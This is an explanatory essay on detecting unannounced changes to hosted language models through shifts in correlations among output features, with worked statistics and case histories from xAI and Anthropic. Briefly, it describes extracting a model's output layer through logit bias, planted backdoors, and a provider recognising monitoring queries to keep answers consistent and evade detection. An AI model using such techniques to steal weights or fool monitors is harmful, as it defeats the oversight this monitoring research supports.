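# Detecting silent updates to hosted AI models from changes in the correlations among their outputs

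## Silent updates and the statistics needed to detect them

A silent update is a change to a hosted AI model, or to the system serving it, that the provider does not announce to users. Hosting makes such changes easy because the model runs on the provider's computers and users see only its responses. Users send text to an endpoint, which is one address at which one provider serves one named model, and the provider can change the model or the serving system without changing the name.

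Change-point detection, the branch of statistics concerned with finding when a series of measurements began to behave differently, offers one possible way to notice a silent update. A user measures many features of each output, tracks how strongly the features correlate with one another, and treats a shift in those correlations as a sign that something behind the endpoint has changed. Statisticians developed this method with gene expression and climate records in mind, and their two papers on it include no test on a hosted AI model.

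### What can change behind an endpoint

A large language model consists of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to score every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A provider can replace the weights, or fine-tune them by training the model a little further on new examples. It can also quantize them, which means storing them at lower numerical precision. This makes the model cheaper to run and changes its outputs slightly. Other changes don't affect the weights. The provider can edit the system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of every user's message, and changing one line of it can alter every answer. The provider can also change the serving software, including its numerical routines, or the chips it runs on.

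*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts all of these as changes and doesn't try to distinguish them, since any systematic shift in the outputs can break an application or spoil an experiment. The paper also lists possible motives. Providers want faster inference, or need to block a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions). Some might quietly serve quantized versions to save money, or switch to lighter models at peak traffic. An attacker or a rogue insider could plant a backdoor. The cost-cutting motives are the paper's conjecture, and the documented cases below look more like accidents and unauthorized edits.

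### Three documented cases

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had three incidents in 2025 that involved altered instructions. In one, in February, it briefly censored certain sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change. In another, in May, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users. xAI said an employee had made a change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI then promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from editing them without review.

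The third incident came two months later. According to the Grok team's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code upstream of the chatbot reactivated deprecated instructions late on July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic material during that time. The following week, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that a line the team blamed for the posts was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. So even when a provider promises to publish its prompts, the published record may not match what is running.

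Anthropic's faults in the summer of 2025 were much harder to pin down than Grok's behavior, which people noticed without statistics. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug lasted from August 5 to September 4 and degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with the impact growing from August 29. Anthropic opened the incident only around the time that bug ended. Its later postmortem, summarized in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), traced the trouble to three separate faults. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration on servers using Google's TPU chips corrupted token generation for several models in late August, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic denied ever lowering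 quality to cope with demand. That may well be true, but it makes no difference for detection, because accidents in the serving system also change the outputs.

The 2026 case is messier. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* the company traced a month of complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to three changes:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium.
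- On March 26 it shipped a caching change with a bug. Once a session had sat idle for over an hour, the tool discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn.
- On April 16 it added a system-prompt line that capped most final responses at 100 words.

The first change was not silent, because a dialog in the product explained it. For the other two, Anthropic's account mentions no notice to users at the time. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop on one evaluation turned up only when a broader set was run afterwards. The API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, was unaffected throughout. A monitor on the API would correctly have found no change, so users have to monitor the product they actually use.

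### Who relies on an endpoint staying the same

Many providers put a version in an endpoint's name, which suggests that the model behind it is fixed. Chauvin and colleagues describe three groups that rely on this. Developers test an application against the model once and then build on the result. Researchers publish findings that others can reproduce only if the model is still there. Regulators assess a model for compliance at the start and assume that the endpoint will keep serving it. None of these groups has a practical way to check whether the model has changed, and endpoints do change, more often at some providers than at others.

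User complaints are a poor substitute for testing whether a model has changed. Anthropic found the first reports in March 2026 hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had canceled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Both the company and its users lacked a measurement of how much the outputs normally vary.

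### Why asking the same question again proves little

Comparing a saved answer with a later answer to the same question is not enough to detect an update, because an unchanged model's answers also vary.

One is deliberate. Software usually draws the next token at random, with probabilities that depend on the model's scores and on a setting called temperature. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

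$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", with scores of 2 and 1, at a temperature of 1. (The scores are invented, and the percentages are calculated from them.) It answers "yes" 73% of the time, and two answers from the unchanged model disagree 39% of the time. A silent update then raises the score for "yes" to 2.2. The model now answers "yes" 77% of the time, and an old answer disagrees with a new one 38% of the time, slightly less often than two old answers disagree. Detecting the change from 73% to 77% would take about 2,100 answers from before the update and as many from after it, by the standard sample-size formula with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

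Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness by making the software always take the highest-scoring token, but the scores themselves still fluctuate. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to candidate tokens) varied around their averages from one request to the next. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny fluctuation determines which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer can then differ.

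A test can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. The routing error of August 2025 affected 16% of requests in its worst hour. If it had struck requests independently, ten test questions sent in that hour would all have missed it about 17% of the time (0.84^10), and more often in any other hour.

The distribution of the answers, meaning how often each possible answer occurs, should therefore stay constant. Comparing distributions of whole texts is hard, so a monitor reduces each output to a list of *p* numbers, called its feature vector. Each feature vector counts as one observation.

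### Two features and one correlation

This example records two features of each answer: whether it is long and whether it contains a numbered list. The counts below are invented and cover 100 answers before a silent update and 100 after it.

| | With a list | Without a list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, before | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Short answers, before | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Long answers, after | 25 | 25 | 50 |
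| Short answers, after | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Half the answers are long both before and after the update, and the share that contain lists also stays at half. Someone who tracked either feature alone would find no change. But before the update the long answers were the ones with lists, and afterward an answer's length is unrelated to whether it contains a list.

Correlation measures this. Each feature is first standardized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation is the average, over all answers, of the product of the two standardized values. In this example, scoring "long" and "with a list" as +1 and their opposites as −1 gives values that are already standardized. Before the update, 80 answers have a product of +1 and 20 have a product of −1, so the correlation is 0.6. After the update, half the products are +1 and half are −1, so the correlation is 0.

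With more features, every pair has its own correlation, and the correlation matrix is the table of all of them. Each feature correlates perfectly with itself, and the order within a pair does not matter, so *p* features give *p*(*p*−1)/2 distinct correlations between features. The number grows from 1 for two features to 4,950 for a hundred.

Standardizing removes each feature's average and spread, so an update that made every answer exactly fifty words longer would not change the correlation matrix. The April 2026 prompt line, which capped response length, would probably have shown up first in a plain average of word counts. A correlation test supplements simple averages because it can detect updates that they miss.

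### Finished records and live streams

Estimated correlations vary too. In the example, with a true correlation of 0.6, estimates from batches of 100 answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.08. An estimate of 0.53 would therefore be unremarkable, but an estimate of 0 would suggest a change. A statistical test formalizes this judgment. It rejects the null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed, only when the data would be very surprising if that assumption were true. The change point is the moment at which the distribution of the observations changes.

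The form of the test depends on whether all the data have been collected. Li and Gao (2023), in *Efficient Change Point Detection and Estimation in High-Dimensional Correlation Matrices*, test a finished record of *T* observations against the null hypothesis that all *T* share one correlation matrix. If the test rejects the null, a second procedure estimates where in the record the change happened and which pairs of features it involved. Their method is designed for data that can have far more features than observations, and they applied it to gene expression and to FRED-MD, a collection of US economic series. The equivalent for a hosted model is a researcher with six months of saved outputs who wants to know whether they all came from the same system.

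Gao, Xie and Li (2025), in *Online Window-Limited Change Detection in Correlation Structure*, study live detection, where observations keep arriving and the decision to raise an alarm can use only those received so far. Their method needs reference data collected while the system is assumed to be unchanged, and compares recent observations with it. They wanted to forecast El Niño events, which are preceded by stronger links between different parts of the Pacific, and to detect small earthquakes using sensor networks. On observations from 1974 to 2024, the method caught 13 of 15 El Niño events with almost no false alarms.

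A live monitor tests continuously, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. Gao and colleagues therefore judge a detector by two quantities. The average run length, or ARL, is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. A longer ARL generally means a longer delay, so the usual approach is to fix a minimum ARL and minimize the delay.

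The two-feature example shows how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose a monitor computes the correlation separately for each batch of 100 answers and raises an alarm when the correlation falls below a set level. The figures here come from a normal approximation and assume that the update happens between two batches.

| Alarm level | ARL | Delay if the correlation drops to 0 | Delay if it drops to 0.5 |
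|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 4,400 answers | 100 answers | 410 answers |
| 0.36 | 74,000 answers | 100 answers | 1,900 answers |

At one question an hour, the looser level gives a false alarm about every six months and takes 17 days to catch the small change. The stricter level gives a false alarm about every eight years and takes 11 weeks to catch the same change. For the large change, the stricter level adds no delay. Part of the delay in catching the small change arises because the rule tests each batch separately, whereas tests in the CUSUM family accumulate evidence over time or over candidate change points.

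## Choosing which outputs to measure

A correlation test works on feature vectors, so a user has to decide which *p* numbers to record from each output. A bad choice can make the test useless no matter how many outputs the user collects. The easiest mistake to make is building one feature vector from several outputs.

### Why separate calls don't correlate

Suppose a user sends the same fifty questions every hour, counts the words in each answer, and treats the fifty counts as one observation. The word count for question A is *f*(A, *U*<sub>A</sub>), where *f* represents the model and the system serving it, and *U*<sub>A</sub> represents the random draws made during that call. The call for question B has its own draws, *U*<sub>B</sub>. If *f* and both questions stay fixed, the two counts vary only with their separate draws, so their true correlation is zero.

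A silent update replaces *f* with another function *g*. But *g*(A, *U*<sub>A</sub>) and *g*(B, *U*<sub>B</sub>) also depend on separate random numbers, so their correlation is still zero. Even if every answer doubled in length, the correlation matrix would not change.

Other monitoring work relies on this independence. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes each interaction with a completion-style model as independent, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) assumes independent generations to keep the mathematics tractable.

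Shared serving noise is the exception. Two calls processed in the same batch, or on the same faulty server, can be disturbed in the same way, which makes their results correlate. This correlation might reveal some serving faults, but it would also rise and fall with ordinary load, so it is a poor basis for an alarm.

The features therefore have to come from the same output. The length of an answer and the presence of a list in it both depend on the same draws, so they can correlate, and an update can change how strongly. (Several turns of one conversation count as a single output here, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.)

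### Log probabilities at one position

Some endpoints return log probabilities (logprobs) for the *k* most likely tokens at each output position. A request for a single token can therefore yield up to 20 features at almost no cost.

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of its 813 listed endpoints, 710 responded, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs. Fireworks AI and Azure gave 5 per position, xAI gave 8, and the other providers gave 20. The share may well be lower now, since Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) call such access "increasingly rare" in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*. Providers presumably restrict it because logprobs help outsiders steal parts of a model.

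Where logprobs are available, they come with a built-in dependence. The logprob of token *i* is its score minus a term that all the tokens share:

$$\log P_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

When one token's score rises, the shared term rises and every other logprob falls. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and serving adds small, independent noise of equal variance to their scores. The formula above then gives a correlation of 0.42 between the logprobs of the two unlikely tokens, although their scores are unrelated. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 but not the noise, the formula gives −0.14. So the correlations between raw logprobs depend partly on the average probabilities. This can help detect updates, but it makes an alarm harder to interpret.

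Subtracting one reference token's logprob from all the others removes the shared term, because log *P<sub>i</sub>* − log *P<sub>r</sub>* equals *z<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>r</sub>*. In the same example, the two differences correlate at 0.5 both before and after the update.

The list of most likely tokens also varies from call to call, so some responses lack logprobs for some tokens. Chauvin and colleagues fill each gap with the lowest logprob in that response. This is reasonable for their test, which compares averages, but in a correlation test it would give identical values to two tokens missing from the same response, which pushes their correlation up. It seems safer to use only tokens that appear in every reference response and to count separately how often they go missing later.

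The source of the variation also matters. With one fixed prompt, the logprobs at the first output position don't depend on which tokens are sampled, so they vary only because of serving noise. Their correlations describe how small numerical errors spread through the model, and a perfectly repeatable system would have no variation to correlate. Varying the prompt produces much more variation but introduces the traffic problem described below.

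### Why a model's scores have a structure of their own

There is a good reason to expect correlations between token scores to differ from model to model. In a typical language model, the last step starts from a hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers that represents the text so far. Multiplying *h* by the output layer *W*, a table of weights with one row for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary, gives the scores, or logits:

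$$z = Wh, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(z) = W\,\operatorname{Cov}(h)\,W^{\top}$$

Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The second equation means that an update can change the covariances between scores in two ways, by changing *W* or by changing how *h* varies. An edit to the system prompt doesn't change *W*, so it can affect the covariances only by changing how *h* varies. If the edit added the same vector to every hidden state, the covariances wouldn't change.

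The equation also limits the rank of the covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the scores can vary, to at most *d*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a *d* of 4,096, the scores lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions within a 100,000-dimensional space. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, call this subspace the model's image and use it as a signature. Any *d* linearly independent full outputs (logprobs for the whole vocabulary) determine the image, and a least-squares fit then shows whether a new output lies inside it. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. An output from one checkpoint of the 70-million-parameter model fitted that checkpoint's image but not the images of the checkpoints just before and after it.

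They also proposed a way to read the type of update from what changes:

| What changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Neither the scores nor the image | No update |
| The scores but not the image | An edited hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that spared the output layer |
| The image, by a low-rank amount | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank correction to the weights |
| The image as a whole | Full fine-tuning |

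The table follows from the algebra. The experiment supports the idea that training changes the image, but the paper leaves an efficient algorithm for detecting LoRA updates to future work.

The practical obstacle is getting full outputs. Finlayson and colleagues used logit bias, a setting that lets users raise the scores of chosen tokens, to bring hidden tokens into the returned list a few at a time. They estimated that one image would cost $410 to $2,724 for a model like OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, depending on the algorithm. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024) rebuilds the same kind of space in the same way. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing part of a production language model*, recovered the output layer itself, up to symmetries, of two older OpenAI models for under $20. These methods don't work on an API without logit bias.

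Later signatures are even more sensitive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the fact that most models normalize the hidden state before the last step, which confines the scores to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. One full output was enough to identify the right model among four, and to distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint. The 2026 work on token rankings needs only the order of the tokens. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the altered model could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings tested. But telling Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version took the top 2,481 tokens of a ranking, and the endpoints in the 2025 count returned at most 20.

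Twenty logprobs are too few to reveal the rank limit, because they can vary in at most 20 directions and the limit is 4,096. They could still expose some changes in precision. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, infers the number format of a model's scores from a single call by searching for a value of the shared term that maps the logprobs back onto numbers the format can represent. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds that the probabilities of longer continuations also have an approximately low-rank structure.

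These results make it plausible that an update would change the correlations between a few logprobs. The evidence is indirect, because these methods rely on exact geometry or number formats, whereas a correlation test estimates a correlation matrix from noisy samples.

### Features of the text itself

On endpoints without logprobs, a user can measure only the text. Dima and colleagues scored texts with two dictionary-based programs, LIWC for psychological and stylistic categories and VADER for sentiment, and with two measures of lexical diversity (the range of words used). They had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, including 2,000 reviews from each model, and compared the distribution of each feature between models. These simple features were enough to distinguish the models. But the models were known to differ in size and generation, and a silent update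 may be far subtler.

They tested each feature separately, and Fisher's method, one of the ways they combined the results, requires the tests to be independent. Scores computed from the same text are seldom independent. Lexical diversity, for example, depends on text length, so it will tend to correlate with any other score that does. A correlation test uses these relationships instead of assuming they don't exist. A user could add behavioral features, such as whether the model refused, whether it wrote code, or how many headings it used.

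Text embeddings take less work. An embedding model converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *LLMmap* (2024), a tool that identifies models from their answers to set questions, builds a related list of numbers, or signature, for each model. *LLMmap* compared the signatures of five models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the original's to measure how far each had diverged. After fine-tuning, one of the five had begun to identify itself as an OpenAI model.

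An alarm based on embeddings is hard to explain because nobody can say in plain words what an individual number in an embedding measures. The embedding model also has to stay fixed. A hosted one can be silently updated too, so the user should run a local copy.

### How a change in traffic imitates an update

It is tempting to monitor the answers to real users' requests, which cost nothing extra. The trouble is that correlations depend on what people ask as well as on the model. The law of total covariance separates the two influences. For features *X* and *Y* and a type of request *Q*,

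$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=E[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y\mid Q)]+\operatorname{Cov}(E[X\mid Q],\,E[Y\mid Q])$$

The first term is the average covariance within each type of request. The second arises because different requests get different answers on average.

In an invented example that again uses length and lists, half the requests are for recipes, where 90% of answers are long and 90% contain a list. The other half are factual questions, where both shares are 10%. Within each type, length and lists are unrelated, so the first term is zero. Across all answers, however, their correlation is 0.64, because recipes tend to have both features and factual answers tend to have neither. If recipes grow to 90% of requests while the model stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.39, and a monitor may well raise a false alarm.

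A fixed panel of prompts prevents this. With only one prompt, *Q* never varies and the second term disappears. With many prompts in constant proportions, the second term stays constant until the endpoint changes. Drawing each prompt at random from the panel also suits the live test of Gao and colleagues, whose theory requires independent observations from one distribution. Going through the panel in order keeps the mix exactly constant in any window that covers whole cycles, but successive observations then follow a pattern, which the theory doesn't cover.

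A varied panel can also reveal changes in correlation that a single prompt would miss. Suppose an update makes factual answers as likely to be long as recipes. Length and list use are still uncorrelated within each type, so a monitor that used only factual questions would detect no change in correlation. Across the panel, the correlation drops from 0.64 to zero.

A panel covers only what its designer thought to include. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a provider could recognize monitoring queries and keep answering them consistently, at some risk to its reputation.

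### Constant features and the number of pairs

A feature that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation with anything else is undefined. This happens often at temperature zero. In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues sent 20,000 very short prompts to each of nine open models, three times each at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 105 and 1,182 of the prompts produced more than one first token. For the other 94% or more, a feature based on the first token would have been constant. A user has to leave such features out of the correlation matrix but can monitor them with a simpler rule, since any change in a feature that has never varied is informative in itself. Features that rarely vary or take extreme values cause subtler problems.

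Near-duplicate measures are also worth removing. Word count and character count will have a correlation close to 1 before and after almost any update, so including both adds more pairs to compare but very little information.

Each added pair of features is another opportunity for a large correlation to appear by chance. The last column of this table gives the median size of the largest correlation estimated from 200 outputs when the features are independent and Gaussian, so that all the true correlations are zero.

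| Features | Pairs | Largest correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 0.30 |

An update that changed a single correlation by 0.25 would be hard to find among 300 features. But Gao and colleagues found shorter detection delays with more features in their simulations, which they attribute to the additional information in the larger matrix. This benefit should carry over to a hosted model only if its updates change many correlations at once.

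### Updates that leave the correlations alone

Standardizing hides changes that affect only a feature's average or spread. Zou, Yang and colleagues call the insensitivity to spread "scale invariance" in *Structural Testing of High-dimensional Correlation Matrices*. For example, if a user recorded differences between logprobs, an update that multiplied every token score by the same factor would leave the correlation matrix unchanged.

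The two change-point methods handle these shifts differently. Gao and colleagues standardize each window by its own averages and standard deviations, but a pure shift in averages can still briefly change the measured correlations. If the averages of two uncorrelated features both rise by one standard deviation, the correlation is 0.2 when half the window predates the update, because both features tend to be lower in the old half than in the new half. The correlation returns to zero once the window contains only new outputs, so a monitor that hasn't raised an alarm by then probably won't.

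Li and Gao standardize once, over the whole record. Suppose two features correlate at 0.6 throughout and an update halfway through doubles the spread of both. Applying their formula gives 0.24 for the first half and 0.96 for the second. The test could then correctly report that something changed, but the user would be wrong to conclude that the features had become more closely related. (Both this example and the previous one are calculated from the papers' formulas.)

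Correlation also measures only straight-line relationships. If an update made both very short and very long answers more likely to contain lists, and medium-length answers less likely to, the correlation between length and lists might not change.

Other updates go undetected because they affect something the user didn't measure. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. The logprobs of the first token would stay the same, and only a feature that depends on the rest of the answer, such as its length, could change.

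## Testing a finished record for a change in correlations

Li and Gao's test for a finished record takes *T* feature vectors in order of arrival and checks whether their correlation matrix changed at some point. Because that point isn't known in advance, the test checks almost every position and combines the results.

### From a record to one number per pair

The procedure has five steps:

1. Standardize each feature, using its average and standard deviation over the whole record.
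2. Split the record after observation *t*. Compute one correlation matrix from the observations up to *t* and another from the rest.
3. For every pair of features *i* and *j*, take the difference between the two correlations and square it. This gives *v<sub>t</sub>*(*i*,*j*).
4. Repeat for every *t* from 2 to *T*−2 and average the squared differences, with weight *t*(*T*−*t*)/*T*. This gives one number per pair, *w*(*i*,*j*).
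5. Declare a change if *w*(*i*,*j*) exceeds a threshold for any pair. The threshold comes from copies of the record with randomly flipped signs.

In symbols, step 4 is

$$w(i,j)=\frac{1}{T-3}\sum_{t=2}^{T-2}\frac{t(T-t)}{T}\,v_t(i,j)$$

The weights reduce the influence of splits near either end, which leave very few observations on one side and make that side's correlation estimates extremely noisy. In a record of 100 observations, the weight is 25 at the middle split and about 2 at the outermost ones.

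### Signal, noise and the constant β

Suppose the correlation between two features changes from *ρ*<sub>1</sub> to *ρ*<sub>2</sub> after observation *t*<sub>0</sub>. For features with mean zero and variance one, Li and Gao show that the squared difference at the correct split has the expected value

$$E[v_{t_0}(i,j)]=(\rho_1-\rho_2)^2+\frac{\beta_1-\rho_1^2}{t_0}+\frac{\beta_2-\rho_2^2}{T-t_0}$$

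The first term is the change itself. The other two are noise, which makes the estimated correlations differ even when the true ones are equal. The constant *β* is *E*[(*x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*)²], the average squared product of the two standardized features, and it can differ before and after the change. It affects the noise because an estimated correlation is an average of products *x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*, each with variance *β* − *ρ*², and averaging *t*<sub>0</sub> of them divides that variance by *t*<sub>0</sub>. For Gaussian features, *β* is 1 + 2*ρ*². When extreme values of both features tend to occur in the same output, *β* is larger and a change of a given size takes more data to detect.

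In the earlier example of long answers and numbered lists, the correlation was 0.6 in 100 answers before an update and 0 in 100 answers after it. Both features took only the values +1 and −1, so their squared product was always 1 and *β* = 1. At the correct split, the signal is 0.36 and the noise is 0.64/100 + 1/100, or about 0.016.

At a wrong split, one side mixes old and new outputs, which shrinks the signal. If the split comes too early, the formula multiplies (*ρ*<sub>1</sub> − *ρ*<sub>2</sub>)² by (*T*−*t*<sub>0</sub>)²/(*T*−*t*)², and if it comes too late, by *t*<sub>0</sub>²/*t*². Splitting the 200 answers after the 50th instead of the 100th cuts the signal from 0.36 to 0.16. After averaging over all the splits, *w* has an expected value of about 7.9. It would have been 0.64 if the correlation had stayed at 0.6. (These figures are calculated from the paper's formulas.)

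When nothing has changed, the weight in *w* exactly cancels the effect of the split on the noise, so the expected value of *w* is *β* − *ρ*² however long the record is. For independent features that is 1. But this is the average for one pair, and the test looks at the largest of them all. With 100 independent Gaussian features there are 4,950 pairs, and the largest *w* will typically be around 8 with no change at all. The threshold has to be higher still, at about 11 if it comes from 30 sign-flipped copies, the number Li and Gao recommend. (Both values are large-sample approximations calculated from the Anderson–Darling distribution, which *w* approximately follows when nothing has changed.)

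So the correlation between a single pair of features has to change a lot to be noticed on its own. By the same approximation, with 100 features and a change halfway through the record, one correlation would have to move by about 1 in a record of 100 outputs, for example from 0.5 to −0.5, and by about 0.3 in a record of 1,000.

### Locating the change

If the test finds a change, a second procedure estimates when it happened. It keeps only the pairs whose *w* exceeds a lower threshold and computes, for each split,

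$$U(t)=\frac{1}{T^4}\left\|\,t(T-t)\left(\tilde\rho_{1:t}-\tilde\rho_{t+1:T}\right)\right\|^2$$

The two *ρ̃* terms are the lists of surviving correlations before and after the split, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. *U* is a CUSUM statistic that compares candidate change points, and the estimated change point is the *t* at which *U* is largest.

Li and Gao prove that the estimate is consistent, meaning that its position as a fraction of the record converges to the true one as the record grows. They also prove that the surviving pairs are eventually exactly those that changed. The theorems assume that every standardized feature *x* is sub-Gaussian, which means that for some positive constants *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>, the probability that |*x*| exceeds *ε* is at most *C*<sub>1</sub>exp(−*C*<sub>2</sub>*ε*²). Extreme values must therefore become rare at least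 as fast as they do in a Gaussian distribution. Yes-or-no features satisfy this assumption. A word count with an occasional enormous answer satisfies it only because providers cap the length of outputs, so the theorems offer little assurance for such a feature at realistic sample sizes.

The theorems also require the lower threshold to keep rising as *p* and *T* grow, but in the procedure it doesn't. Li and Gao set it at the 95th percentile of all the entries from the sign-flipped copies. For independent features, that percentile stays near 2.5 however many features or observations there are (again calculated from the Anderson–Darling distribution). About one unchanged pair in twenty will therefore pass the lower threshold, which could mean about 250 false entries with 100 features. A user who wants to know which features an update affected should rely on the pairs that pass the higher detection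 threshold.

The estimated dates are much more reliable than the list of pairs. In simulated Gaussian records of 100 observations on 50 or more features, where the change came after the 50th observation, the estimates averaged about 52, with a standard deviation of about 3. They were almost as accurate when the change involved only half the features.

### How often the test finds a change

Li and Gao simulated 200 records for each setting, each with 100 Gaussian observations of 20 to 500 features. The features started out uncorrelated, and in most settings all the correlations then rose to 0.5. For comparison, they used a method from *Estimating a change point in a sequence of very high-dimensional covariance matrices* (Dette, Pan and Yang, 2018), which tests for changes in covariances, including each feature's variance. The table gives the share of records each test got right.

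| Correlations | Correlation test, 20 features | Correlation test, 500 features | Covariance method, 20 features | Covariance method, 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 99% | 85% | 98% |
| 0 to 0.5 halfway | 77% | 89.5% | 74.5% | 22.5% |
| 0 to 0.5 halfway, half the features only | 52.5% | 79.5% | 53.5% | 17% |
| 0 to 0.5 after three-quarters | 49.5% | 67% | 53% | 11.5% |
| 0 to 0.5 to 0.9, in thirds | 96.5% | 98% | 87.5% | 45.5% |
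| 0 to 0.5 and back to 0, in thirds | 7% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 2.5% |

Across all six feature counts, the correlation test passed 97 to 99% of the unchanged records and found the halfway change in 77 to 91% of the others. More features generally helped, probably because the change raises the expected *w* of each pair by only about 2.5, far short of the threshold. An alarm therefore depends on noise pushing at least one changed pair over the threshold, which is more likely when there are more changed pairs. Adding features wouldn't help in this way if an update altered only a few correlations.

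The no-change records are also an easy case, because their features were all independent of one another, which features measured on the same text won't be.

The comparison probably favors Li and Gao's test somewhat. Dette and colleagues average over splits with the same weights, but they leave out every product of an observation with itself, so the *β* terms disappear and their statistic has an expected value of zero when nothing has changed. They set their threshold with a bootstrap, replacing the products of features with Gaussian noise of matching spread and taking the largest resulting entry. They designed this threshold to select entries for locating a change already known to exist. Li and Gao used it to test whether a change had occurred, and worked from a later version that multiplies the threshold by log log *T*. At *T* = 100 that factor is about 1.5, which makes a change harder to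 declare.

Xu, Shu and colleagues present a newer covariance method in *A Data-Adaptive Integrated Approach to Covariance Change Point Detection in High-Dimensional Settings*. It includes a purpose-built test for a change, and it located changes more accurately than the method of Dette and colleagues in every simulated setting. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Li and Gao compare their method with the other's.

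### Updates that the provider later reverses

In the last row of the table, the correlations rose to 0.5 for the middle third of the record and then returned to 0. The test detected this change in only 4.5 to 7% of records, little more than its false-alarm rate of 1 to 3%, which is worrying for anyone monitoring a hosted model.

The cause is that every split compares everything before it with everything after it. A split at the end of the first third has a correlation of 0 on one side. On the other side, the altered third and the restored third average out to 0.25. A split in the exact middle has an average of about 0.17 on both sides, because a third of each half is altered, so the difference is zero. The difference never exceeds 0.25, and squaring makes that a quarter of the signal from a lasting change. Averaging then gives the most weight to the middle splits, where there is little or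 nothing to find. Overall, the reversed update adds about 0.6 to the expected *w* of each pair, compared with 2.5 for the lasting one. Taking the best split instead of the average wouldn't solve the problem, because the reversed update would still have less than a quarter of the lasting update's signal. (All of this is calculated from the paper's definitions.)

Rollbacks are common, since a provider that discovers a fault normally fixes it. The first of Anthropic's 2025 bugs lasted about a month, so it would have filled the middle third of a three-month record centered on it, as in the simulation. Because the bug affected only some requests, its signal would have been even weaker than the simulated one.

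A reversed update would need a record of about 450 outputs to give the same expected signal as a lasting update gives with 100. Testing only the first two-thirds of the simulated record, which contain a single lasting change, also raises the expected signal, from 0.6 to 1.7, but the user doesn't know where to cut a real record. Wild binary segmentation, which other researchers have applied to covariance changes, avoids this problem by testing many randomly chosen stretches. The threshold then has to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. The user can also keep outputs from before the suspected update and compare each later period with them separately, so that the restored period isn't mixed with the altered one.

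### Changes near the end of the record

Li and Gao pay special attention to changes "in the extreme tail of a sequence", meaning the end of the record, not the tails of a distribution. Detecting such changes matters for hosted models because users want to learn of an update soon after it happens, when they have few outputs from the new system.

The statistics above are poorly suited to detecting a change near the end of the record. In a record of 100 observations, a rise in correlation from 0 to 0.5 adds 2.5 to the expected *w* if it happens halfway, 1.6 if it happens after 75 observations, and only 0.16 after 95. For the same threshold and record length, the smallest change the consistency theorem covers is also 100 times larger 95% of the way through the record than at the middle.

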